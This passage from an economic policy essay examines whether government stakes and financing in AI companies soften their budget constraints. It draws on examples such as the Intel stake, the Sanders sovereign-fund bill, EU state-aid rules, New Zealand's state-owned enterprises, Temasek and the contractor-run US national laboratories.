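The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, gives reasons to worry about a shared failure. It calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and finds that stress in one market has become more likely to spread to others. The largest cloud companies are on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total and about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the industry, including chipmakers and data-centre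 operators, is borrowing more than the British government.

The Bank also put the total exposure of six companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX) at just over $4 trillion, according to *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026). This is the sum of their debts, leases, purchase commitments and guarantees, including promises to pay if other companies can't, and not a forecast of losses. These private guarantees resemble the public one that Friar described, but they have contracts, limits and usually a price, and the companies that give them can fail.

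The Bank did not predict a government rescue, and it found that the British financial system had coped well with the market swings of 2026. But a government that would let an AI developer close might still step in to protect pension funds and banks from the losses.

In that case the government or central bank would probably help the lenders first, for instance by buying bonds that nobody else wanted. AI companies' owners could still lose everything, as Tsinghua Unigroup's did. But lenders who expected such help would charge less interest, so the companies would get part of the benefit before any rescue happened.

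The Bank notes that public debt is rising relative to GDP around the world, which reduces governments' capacity to respond to shocks. Under the deep-pockets argument, high public debt makes a refusal to rescue a company more believable. It could also just make the rescue smaller or later, since the United States borrowed heavily to respond to both the 2008 crisis and the pandemic.

### Four government stakes

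Governments are meanwhile acquiring, or discussing, shares in technology companies on very different terms.

| Stake | How the state gets its shares | Voting power | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel (US) | Paid $8.9 billion for just under 10% | Votes with the board on most matters, with no board seat | In force |
| Sanders's bill (US) | One-time tax of 50%, paid in shares | Full, through a seven-member commission | Not passed |
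| OpenAI's offer (US) | OpenAI would give 5% | No terms announced | Apparently no deal |
| Sovereign AI Unit (UK) | Invests from a budget of up to £500 million | Varies by investment | Operating |

Under the terms Intel announced in August 2025, the government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. Intel received little new money, because the $8.9 billion consisted of federal awards it had already won but not yet collected. The government also received the right to buy about another 5% at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories within five years.

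This option affects Intel's decisions even though the stake is otherwise passive. Intel's factory business lost about $13 billion in 2024, and some investors wanted the company to separate it. At the April 2026 share price of roughly $83, selling control of the factories would have let the government buy some 240 million shares for $63 less than each was worth, costing the other shareholders about $15 billion. Washington has a plausible security reason for wanting an American company to keep these factories, but it has also made it expensive for Intel to leave a loss-making business.

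Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the most radical proposal on 18 June 2026. It would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a tax in the form of half their shares, which would go into a sovereign wealth fund. The president would nominate the fund's seven commissioners from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. The commissioners would use the fund's votes to block company decisions that they thought harmed the public, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by Sanders's Senate office. The office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% annual dividend would pay every American more than $1,000.

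Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* explains that the fund couldn't sell its shares, so the money would have to come from company dividends. Before Anthropic's listing, investors expected it to be worth at least $1.8 trillion. A 5% dividend on that value, paid to all shareholders, would cost $90 billion a year, about 13 times the company's annualized free cash flow in the first half of 2026. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. The fund would have to pay far less at first, or its commissioners would have to press companies to pay dividends with money they needed for chips.

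The bill would also require groups such as Google to separate their AI businesses from their other businesses within 90 days, according to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*. The separated companies couldn't share owners, executives or credit with the rest of the group. Separation would harden their budget constraints by ending the subsidy from advertising profits, but the bill would also make the federal government the largest shareholder in each company.

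OpenAI has discussed giving the government much less, 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times story summarised in BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Altman suggested that the other leading AI companies do the same, according to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026). If the fund held 5% of the companies that Sanders wants to tax, it would be worth about $700 billion by his estimate, and a 5% dividend would pay each American about $100 a year.

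As of July, the White House and Anthropic had not discussed a government stake in the company, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026). But President Trump likes the general idea and has said that "pieces could be given to the American public".

Britain's Sovereign AI Unit works more like a venture capital fund. The government set it up in 2025 to invest in British AI companies and chose James Wise, a partner at the venture capital firm Balderton, to chair it. Its budget is about 1% of what Anthropic raised in May 2026. Losing all of it would barely affect Britain's public finances, and no company is likely to assume the unit could rescue it. But a larger ministry could still put money into a company the unit had made prominent.

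The November 2026 midterms gave the Democrats both houses of Congress from January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) argues that strong AI legislation has become much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it. Sanders's bill will lapse when the old Congress ends, so he would have to reintroduce it. Even a deal with OpenAI might need Congress to act, because the sovereign wealth fund that Trump called for in February 2025 doesn't formally exist. Leddy cites policy analyst Tad DeHaven's view that a president can't create one by executive order. A government department could hold the shares instead, as with Intel.

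### Does a stake make rescue more likely?

A shareholder government recovers part of what it spends on a rescue, because its own shares keep some value. Let *C* be the cost of the rescue, *V* the value of the rescued company, *s* the government's share of it, and *B* the value the government places on keeping the company open for other reasons. A government that gives the money away will do so if

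*sV* + *B* > *C*.

Suppose a company needs $20 billion and would then be worth $15 billion. Private investors won't provide the money, because they would lose $5 billion even if they received the whole company in return. A government with no shares would pay only if the company's survival were worth at least $20 billion to it for other reasons. A 5% stake lowers that threshold only to $19.25 billion, while Sanders's 50% stake would lower it to $12.5 billion.

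The government could also demand shares in exchange for its money. If it takes over the entire company and wipes out the old shareholders, it gets $15 billion back regardless of how much it owned before, and it pays for the rescue if *B* exceeds $5 billion. The form of a rescue matters much more than a small earlier stake. A full takeover also punishes the previous owners, which deters other companies from relying on a rescue. A government would find it harder to wipe out shareholders if half of the shares belonged to a fund that paid every voter a dividend.

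A fund with a share of every leading AI company would have less reason to save any one of them, but more reason to want a rescue if they all fell together. Suppose a fund owns 5% of each of five AI companies, all worth $200 billion. One fails, its customers move to the other four, and their combined value rises by $120 billion. The five companies' total value falls by $80 billion, so the fund loses $4 billion, while a government with a 5% stake in only the failed company would lose $10 billion.

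A government can own shares in a company and still let it fail. In December 2008 the US Treasury put $2.3 billion into CIT, a lender to small businesses, in exchange for preferred shares. CIT asked for more help the following July. The government refused, and CIT filed for bankruptcy in November, which wiped out the Treasury's investment. By contrast, the Treasury put $25 billion into Citigroup in October 2008 and another $20 billion within a month.

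The US government held shares in both CIT and Citigroup, so its stakes can't explain why it let CIT fail but not Citigroup. CIT had about $70 billion of assets and Citigroup about $2 trillion. Officials thought the financial system could absorb CIT's failure but feared it couldn't absorb Citigroup's.

Intel doesn't provide a comparable test, because its shares have quadrupled and it hasn't needed a rescue. But a minister who has boasted of a $27 billion profit would be embarrassed to see it disappear, since anyone can look up the share price, and might direct government orders to Intel to prevent this.

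Outsiders may also treat a government stake as a promise of rescue, even if the government has no legal duty to provide one. If lenders charge less because the government is a shareholder, managers will borrow more, so a later failure will do more damage and the government will find it harder to refuse a rescue. Researchers could look for this effect by comparing a company's borrowing costs with those of similar companies before and after the government bought its stake.

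### Arguments for and against stakes

Supporters of public stakes appeal to fairness. Sanders argues that AI companies built their models from humanity's collective knowledge and should return part of the value. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, replies that the government can share the gains through broad taxes without owning shares. A tax on profits would collect little from companies that report losses while their value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars, so Sanders wants to tax the shares themselves. But Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested a higher tax on capital gains, which would tax much of that increase when shareholders sell.

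Critics also doubt that taking half of a company's shares would be legal. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, by Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute, cites the constitutional rule that the government must pay for private property it takes. Calling the transfer a tax would not necessarily satisfy a court. A voluntary gift like OpenAI's avoids this objection, though Huddleston and DeHaven question how voluntary a deal can be when the government also controls a company's contracts, permits and antitrust cases.

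Companies may benefit from giving shares away. S. Yash Kalash (2026), a fellow at a Canadian policy institute, argues in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that the largest AI companies have lost public trust and that a limited public stake could restore some of it. Kalash adds that giving up a little equity may cost a company less than harsh regulation or a forced break-up. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, thinks this kind of insurance against regulation and competition may be the main attraction.

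A $1 trillion company that gives away 5% of its shares loses $50 billion. If a ruling could halve the company's value, the gift would break even by lowering the chance of that ruling by about ten percentage points. Voters would gain $50 billion in shares but lose some of their protection against the company. Faccio and colleagues found that politically connected firms were bailed out more often, and a government stake would be an unusually visible connection.

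The best argument against government stakes is that the state would have a conflict of interest as both owner and regulator. Kalash accepts this and proposes that an independent fund hold the shares, with few or no votes, and that the companies get no exemption from antitrust or safety law. Supporters can also point out that governments already pressure AI companies in which they hold no shares. The Pentagon, for example, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to change its product to meet military demands. Ownership would add a financial motive for applying such pressure.

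The US Steel case suggests that voting power matters more than the number of shares. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025, the US government received a "golden share", which gives it a veto over certain decisions but no share of the profits. The R Street Institute reports that the Trump administration used the golden share to stop US Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. In Shleifer and Vishny's terms, the government gained control over jobs while the owners bore the cost.

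Sanders would regard a veto as the main benefit of his bill. He told reporters that commissioners could stop decisions that would cause widespread job losses, and he criticised Altman's idea because it wouldn't let the public say no. A passive fund like the one Kalash wants would share the gains without controlling company decisions, so it would satisfy the critics at Cato more than it would Sanders. A government can't remain a passive investor and also have the power to keep a plant open.

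Huddleston and DeHaven also warn that governments may back the wrong company, as they might have done with MySpace or Yahoo. Taking a 5% stake in every leading developer avoids that choice, but the government would then have an interest in protecting the current leaders from newcomers.

Supporters and opponents mostly agree on rescue. The Sanders bill would ban the fund from bailing out AI companies, and his office says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. That is only partly true, because an owner of half a company's shares bears half of any fall in the company's value, even if it paid nothing for them. Kalash wants every public investment to come with terms that rule out automatic rescue and guaranteed government orders, and with arrangements to keep essential public services running if the company fails.

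The arrangements for public services would probably do more than the ban on using the fund. Congress could still vote money separately, and a later Congress could repeal the ban. If hospitals and government offices could switch to another model within a few weeks, the government would lose much less by letting a company close.

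## Ownership rules that have kept budgets hard

A government's promise to refuse companies money, even if written into law, is easier to believe when someone outside the government must approve the payment, or when refusing would do ministers little harm. Several countries have built one of these conditions into how they own or support companies. Each arrangement has stopped some rescues but not others.

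### European Union limits on state aid

EU law generally forbids governments from giving a company an advantage that its competitors don't get. The European Commission enforces the ban and can order a company to repay the money. A government may still invest in a company it owns if a private investor in the same position would have done so.

In the earlier data-centre example, a private owner would have finished the slow centre that could be worth $2 billion, so a government could finish it without giving aid. A private owner would have closed the centre that could be worth only $1.5 billion, so a government that paid to save its jobs would be giving aid. The test rules out refinancing for political reasons but doesn't solve the commitment problem, since private owners also refinance bad projects.

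The Commission can still approve a payment that fails the test, but only on strict terms. The EFTA Surveillance Authority's *Guidelines on State aid for rescuing and restructuring non-financial undertakings in difficulty* (2025), which match the EU's 2014 rules, set out these terms. A rescue loan may cover only what the company needs to stay open for six months. In a restructuring, the company, its owners, its creditors or new investors normally have to supply at least half the cost, and existing shareholders must bear the losses before the state puts in capital. A company can receive such help only once in ten years, even if it is sold in the meantime. The authority's reason is that companies expecting a rescue may take excessive risks, the same problem that a soft budget constraint creates.

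The Commission enforced the ten-year rule against Cyprus Airways. The state-owned airline had received a large sum in 2007 and more in 2012 and 2013. Cyprus offered no evidence of the exceptional, unforeseeable circumstances that would have justified a second rescue, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Airways must repay unlawful aid* (2015). On 9 January 2015 the Commission ordered the airline to repay more than €100 million, and it stopped flying that evening. ch-aviation's *Cyprus Airways suspends operations following EC subsidy decision* notes that a state-aid ruling had already closed Hungary's national airline, Malév. The Commission could refuse because it didn't answer to Cypriot voters, though Cyprus also depended on an international bailout and had little money to spare.

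One way governments have got round the rule is to close the company and start another, as Italy did with Alitalia. ch-aviation reports that Malta closed Air Malta in March 2024 and replaced it with a new state airline, backed by €350 million of state aid that the Commission approved on condition that Malta look for a strategic partner within three years. The guidelines bar a new company from rescue aid for its first three years, but they don't stop the state from giving it capital at the start.

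Declaring a crisis is another way around the ten-year limit. Denmark and Sweden put about €1 billion into the airline SAS in 2020 under special pandemic rules, and that money didn't count towards the limit. In June 2024 the Commission approved €1.3 billion more as restructuring aid. More than 200,000 shareholders and subordinated creditors lost their entire holdings in that restructuring, according to CMS's *The European Commission approves restructuring State aid of €1.3 billion*. SAS's managers could reasonably conclude that the airline would survive even if its shareholders lost their money.

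EU governments have given very large amounts of aid under crisis rules. Bernasconi, Domingo Enrich and colleagues (2026), in *State aid in the EU*, put state aid at 0.5–0.8% of GDP between 2000 and 2013, and at 2–2.5% in 2020 and 2021, when it peaked at €330 billion. During the pandemic, heavily indebted firms were significantly more likely than others to receive aid, as one would expect from rescues. The link between debt and aid has since weakened. Aid fell to about 1% of GDP in 2024, and crisis schemes accounted for only €16.33 billion of it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU countries cut state aid by €35b as crisis schemes phase out*. The latest crisis framework, for companies hurt by the Middle East conflict, runs until June 2027 and favours farming, fishing, transport and energy-intensive industries.

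For AI start-ups, the more important change is to the definition of a company in difficulty, which now includes a limited company that has lost more than half of its share capital. A start-up that has raised €100 million and lost €60 million is therefore in difficulty even if investors want to fund it. The German business chamber DIHK complains that this test shuts loss-making young companies out of ordinary funding programmes. In July 2026 the Commission proposed to drop the test for some innovative start-ups and planned to adopt new guidelines by the end of the year, according to its press release on Europalov's *(Utkast) Retningslinjer for statsstøtte til redning og omstrukturering av kriserammede ikke-finansielle virksomheter* (2026).

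The complaint is fair, since early losses are normal in AI. But the change would also let a weak company collect one ordinary grant after another, presumably without using up its single rescue. A public funder could guard against this by capping the total a company can receive from all programmes.

The largest gap in the EU's state aid rules is national security. The EU treaty exempts measures that governments take to protect essential security interests connected with arms production. France could probably use this exemption to justify funding Bull's nuclear-weapons computers. A government that wanted to rescue an AI company would therefore have a reason to give it a defence contract first.

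### Gigafactories and a fixed price for computing time

Governments can support a computing centre without promising to cover its losses, as the EU's planned gigafactories show. EU law allowed governments either to help pay for the machines or to commit in advance to buying computing time. The final design uses the purchase commitment, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026).

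EuroHPC JU's *Call for Tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) provides for seven projects, four medium and three large. In the opening phase, the EU will buy €100 million of computing time from each medium site and €200 million from each large one, and participating states must at least match that amount. The EU's share can't exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Payments start only when a site is ready to operate and stop five years later. The private consortium pays for the building, the running costs and any overrun.

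A large gigafactory would have €400 million of guaranteed public income, or €80 million a year, against an estimated total cost of €4–5 billion or more. If the site never opens, the public bodies owe nothing for computing time. This is a much harder budget constraint than the one on China's local computing centres.

The contract is softer at the point of expansion. Medium sites start with the equivalent of at least 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips and must plan for 75,000. The EU expects to spend up to another €4 billion on expansion across all seven sites, but only if its next long-term budget provides the money. The sites therefore get no expansion money by default, which is an advantage. But a consortium that has built power lines and halls for the full size will ask for the remaining chips, and governments will have to respond while the site is only a third full. The tender is designed to avoid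 a new competition at that stage, whereas South Korea's contest dropped a team at each round. The EU could get a similar effect by expanding only the best three or four sites, if it were willing to disappoint the governments hosting the others.

A price that both sides fix in advance can also become a subsidy. If chip rents fall by 30% a year and the public price doesn't change, a government that paid the market rate in the first year will pay more than four times the market rate in the fifth. The cost is limited and known, so it doesn't soften the budget. A price that followed a published rental index would avoid the subsidy, but bidders would want more money at the start.

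Most of the budget discipline has to come from other customers. Bidders must show evidence of demand, and large American cloud companies may be among the buyers. Open Future objects that this keeps Europe dependent on the firms it hoped to need less. But those firms can refuse to renew their contracts much more easily than a ministry could. If Germany or Spain replaced them with public offices as customers, the site would be more European but its budget would be softer.

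Bids for the large sites were due on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets and commit their share. Open Future's *From Frameworks to Factories* (2026) found that the EU has no consistent way of labelling AI spending across its budget, so it will be hard to check how much each consortium receives in total.

### New Zealand's State-Owned Enterprises Act

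New Zealand tried to make it easier to refuse bailouts by making state firms' losses easier to explain. Under its State-Owned Enterprises Act of 1986, each state firm's main objective is to operate as a successful business, as profitable and efficient as comparable private ones. If the government wants a firm to provide an unprofitable service, it must sign an agreement with the firm to pay all or part of the price. Ministers who give a board formal instructions about its goals or dividend must put them in writing and present them to parliament. The state isn't liable for a firm's debts unless it has expressly guaranteed them.

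Solid Energy, the state coal company, tested that last provision. It had borrowed to expand into lignite processing, wood pellets and biodiesel, and got into financial trouble when coal prices fell. In 2013 its banks exchanged NZ$75 million of loans for preference shares, and the government offered up to NZ$155 million in loans and capital. Coal prices kept falling, and in 2015 the government declined to put in more money. The board placed the company in administration, a form of insolvency. Administrators sold the mines to private buyers, and the banks lost part of their money.

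The state had therefore paid once and refused the second time, and had also agreed to cover much of the cost of restoring the mined land. Even so, the banks learned that a state-owned borrower could fail while the state was solvent. The state probably saved more through an earlier refusal, when, by the prime minister's account, ministers turned down Solid Energy's request for about NZ$1 billion to become a national resources company.

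KiwiRail, the state railway, is subject to the same Act. New Zealand sold its railway in 1993 and bought it back in stages, finishing in 2008. In 2010 the government committed NZ$750 million to a ten-year plan intended to make the company pay its own way. The company didn't, and the government gave it more money in most budgets that followed. In 2015 Treasury officials suggested studying whether to close the network, but ministers instead gave KiwiRail another NZ$400 million over two years.

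The Act gave ministers a straightforward way to refuse a firm support, but whether they had a reason to refuse depended on what would have stopped if the firm had closed. Solid Energy's mines could go on producing coal under new owners, so the government lost little by letting the company fail. Nobody was likely to buy the whole railway, and its freight would have moved onto the roads.

Since 2021 the government has paid for much of the track through the fund that also pays for roads, so the public task has its own budget. That may have helped ministers refuse other requests. In December 2023 they rejected KiwiRail's request for NZ$1.47 billion more for new ferries and harbour works, whose total cost had reached almost NZ$3 billion. KiwiRail cancelled the project and paid the shipbuilder NZ$222 million in all. The government still needed ferries, and in 2025 it ordered two smaller ones through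 a new state company. Often the most a funder can hope for is to stop an expensive project while keeping the service, as the government did here.

A public AI company under such a law would sell at commercial prices and sign a separate contract for each public task, such as building a model for a minority language or giving universities free computing time. The government would also have to be able to let the company fail without a long interruption in service. It could keep its own copy of the model's parameters, data and documentation, so that another firm could run the model within weeks. Without that copy, lenders would have little reason to believe a clause denying a state guarantee.

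Secret work would break the arrangement, because ministers couldn't present parliament with an instruction about an intelligence service's model, and a task that only one customer may know about has no market price. Managers could then blame any loss on work that no outsider was allowed to examine.

### Temasek's distance from ministers

Singapore put a holding company, Temasek, between its politicians and its firms. The government founded Temasek in 1974 with a portfolio of shares in 35 companies, worth S$354 million. By March 2025 the portfolio was worth S$434 billion. The finance ministry owns all of Temasek, but the government says it doesn't direct what Temasek buys and sells. The country's president has to approve the appointment of directors and any use of reserves built up under past governments. Temasek has sold bonds since 2005 without a state guarantee. It has top credit ratings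 but, as with China Mobile, the ratings don't show how much lenders are relying on the government.

The sale of Chartered Semiconductor is the best evidence that Temasek can give up a weak company. Singapore founded the chipmaker in 1987, and it lost money in most years after 2001. Temasek, which held about 62%, put in more capital early in 2009. That September it agreed to sell to an investment company from Abu Dhabi, in a deal that valued Chartered's shares at US$1.8 billion. An owner concerned with prestige might have kept a national chipmaker for decades. But the buyer belonged to another government with more money to spend on chips, so the sale limited Singapore's spending on Chartered more than it limited Chartered's access to state money.

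Temasek bailed out Sembcorp Marine, an oil-rig builder that had been losing money since oil prices fell. It backed share issues of S$2.1 billion in 2020 and S$1.5 billion in 2021, and the company then merged with a rival. Temasek also promised in 2020 to support Singapore Airlines' plan to raise up to S$15 billion, but that rescue is weaker evidence about its discipline because no manager could have prevented the pandemic.

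Critics reply that other countries can't easily copy the model. One party has governed Singapore since 1959, and the prime minister's wife ran Temasek from 2004 to 2021. Ministers stay out of Temasek's decisions because the governing party has chosen not to interfere, much as Gulf rulers chose to protect the profitable firms that Hertog studied. In a country where power changes hands, each new government might replace the board or order it to invest at home. No opposition party has ever inherited Singapore's rules, so whether they would survive a change of government is untested.

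A holding company can also absorb large losses. If Temasek lost S$4 billion on an AI company, it would write off less than 1% of its portfolio. Its distance from ministers may therefore do more to limit political control than to harden the budgets of the firms it owns. A country that put its AI company into such a fund would need to limit how much the fund could invest in it and publish the company's accounts separately from the fund's.

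National security concerns weaken the power to sell. Few governments would now let a foreign state buy their main chipmaker or their national AI developer. If the fund can sell only to domestic buyers and there is only one, the managers know a sale is unlikely.

### Private partners who can refuse

A state can instead own a minority stake in a company and leave control to private investors. In *Reinventing State Capitalism* (2014), Aldo Musacchio and Sergio Lazzarini argue that such a stake can supply scarce capital with less political interference than full ownership. Their main evidence is from Brazil, where the state development bank, BNDES, buys shares in private companies. With Carlos Inoue, they followed listed Brazilian firms from 1995 to 2009. After BNDES bought a stake, firms' return on assets rose, and those with good opportunities but little capital invested more.

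The gains were much smaller when the firm belonged to a business group, which could move money between its companies, and they shrank as Brazil's financial markets developed. A later study by the two and other colleagues, covering BNDES's loans and shareholdings from 2002 to 2009, found no consistent effect on performance or investment. The main effect was lower interest costs for firms that could have borrowed elsewhere. A government stake should therefore help a promising AI start-up in a country with few investors, but do little for the AI division of a telecoms group.

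Brazil's government sometimes intervened in management even as a minority investor. The mining company Vale was private, but BNDES and the pension funds of state firms held large stakes in it. After Vale dismissed workers in the financial crisis and resisted calls to build steel mills, the government pressed for the replacement of its chief executive, Roger Agnelli, who left in 2011. Private investors had even less protection at the oil company Petrobras, where the state held most of the votes. To hold down inflation in the early 2010s, Petrobras sold imported fuel for less than it had paid, and the other shareholders bore much of the loss.

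TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips, is the most successful company that began with a mixture of public and private money. Taiwan's government provided 48.3% of its capital in 1987, the Dutch electronics company Philips 27.5%, and Taiwanese investors the rest. Philips also contributed technology. Intel and Texas Instruments had both declined to invest, which shows that foreign chip companies were free to refuse, so Philips's investment was some evidence that it expected TSMC to succeed. Investment by local business families was weaker evidence, because officials pressured them to take part, as Chris Miller describes in *Chip War* (2022).

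The government didn't need to rescue TSMC, so nobody knows whether Philips would have stopped a bad second payment. TSMC also sold to foreign customers who could compare its prices and quality with their own factories'. The state later reduced its holding to about 6%. Other public chip ventures failed. Without the theory and the Brazilian studies that support shared ownership, TSMC would be weak evidence for it.

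A charter can give private investors a veto. Suppose an AI company needs another $1 billion, which would add only $0.8 billion to its value, and the government values the jobs and prestige at $0.3 billion. A government acting alone would pay. If the charter limits the state to 40% of any new capital, private investors would have to put in $600 million and would receive only $480 million of the added value. They would refuse, and the state couldn't proceed. If the money would add $1.3 billion, their share would be $780 million, and both would pay.

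The government could get around the rule by privately promising the investors a contract, or by amending the charter. It should therefore need the investors' consent to amend the charter, and should publish everything it buys from them. Security rules create another problem, because a partner must see the company's results to judge a new payment, and the partners with the most expertise are often foreign. Few governments developing a model for military use would accept a foreign partner such as Philips.

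### Replacing the operator and keeping the site

Sixteen of the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories are owned by the government but run by a contractor, usually a university, a company or a partnership of both. One of them, Lawrence Livermore, houses the El Capitan supercomputer. The department can dismiss the contractor and keep the buildings, machines and most of the staff. Managers who expect to be replaced therefore gain little from a rescue, as at Tsinghua Unigroup.

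The department has carried out the threat. In 1997 it ended Associated Universities' contract to run Brookhaven, near New York, after 50 years, because of a leak of radioactive tritium. In 2014 a drum of nuclear waste packed by the operators of Los Alamos, in New Mexico, burst in an underground store. The department paid them about $6 million of a possible $63 million fee for that year, and a new partnership took over in 2018.

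Competition for these contracts is limited because few organisations can run a weapons laboratory. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone from 1943 to 2006, and has been a partner in both companies that have run it since. Sitaraman and Parek warn that outsourcing can also weaken a government's understanding of the technology and so lead it to write worse contracts. A department with a weaker understanding would struggle to tell whether a new bidder was better than the current contractor.

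A government that replaces an operator must still decide whether to continue the project. Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider, a contractor-run particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending about $2 billion, because its expected cost had risen from $4.4 billion to more than $11 billion. But Congress kept funding Livermore's National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, as its cost rose from about $1.2 billion to about $3.5 billion. In 2022 the facility produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than the laser light had delivered. A funder that always refused to cover overruns would have missed that result, but would have saved money on many projects that never produced a comparable result.

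A public AI computing centre could work in the same way. The state would own the building and chips, and operators would bid every five years on the cost of each chip-hour that users received. Chips stay useful for about that long, so the ministry should decide whether to buy new ones before it chooses the next operator, to keep bidders out of that decision. The model suits computing centres better than AI developers, where the state is paying mostly for the operator's researchers, who can leave with the operator if it loses the next bid.

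Contractor-run laboratories have also worked under secrecy for 80 years. Officials with security clearance can inspect the work, grade the operator and cut its fee. But secrecy prevents newspapers from comparing costs and bidders without clearance from competing.

### The OECD's guidelines

The OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, published the third edition of its *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* in 2024. The guidelines summarise what governments accept as good practice and include much of what New Zealand put into law in 1986. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

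| What the OECD recommends | What it would require in public AI |
|---|---|
| State explains why it owns the firm and reviews the reasons regularly | A fixed budget that ends with the life of the first chips, and a fresh decision before any more |
| State pays openly for public tasks | A published price for each free chip-hour or minority-language model |
| Firm borrows on market terms, with no automatic guarantee | Loans that lenders expect to lose if customers don't come |
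| Creditors can enforce their claims, including through insolvency | Lenders who can seize the chips and sell them |
| Politicians with power over the firm's business stay off its board | No minister as chair |

Under the guideline in the last row, Saudi Arabia's crown prince would have to step down as head of Humain. But the guidelines are not binding, and neither China nor Saudi Arabia is an OECD member. Even a member government can comply on paper and still influence the company through private calls to its chief executive.

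The right of creditors to seize chips may be the most useful rule for AI. Private lenders already accept chips as security, as they did for the American cloud company CoreWeave in 2023. Suppose a state-owned data centre has $300 million of chips that lose 30% of their value each year. If customers don't come, lenders could sell the chips for $210 million after one year or $147 million after two. They have a reason to sell after the first year, because they would bear the $63 million loss from waiting.

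This works only if the chips can be sold. A government may forbid the sale of machines that have held secret data, and American export rules may limit who can buy them. The government can reduce the problem by keeping classified work on a small separate machine. If that machine uses a tenth of the chips, the ministry can still publish costs, invite bids and allow seizure for the other nine-tenths.
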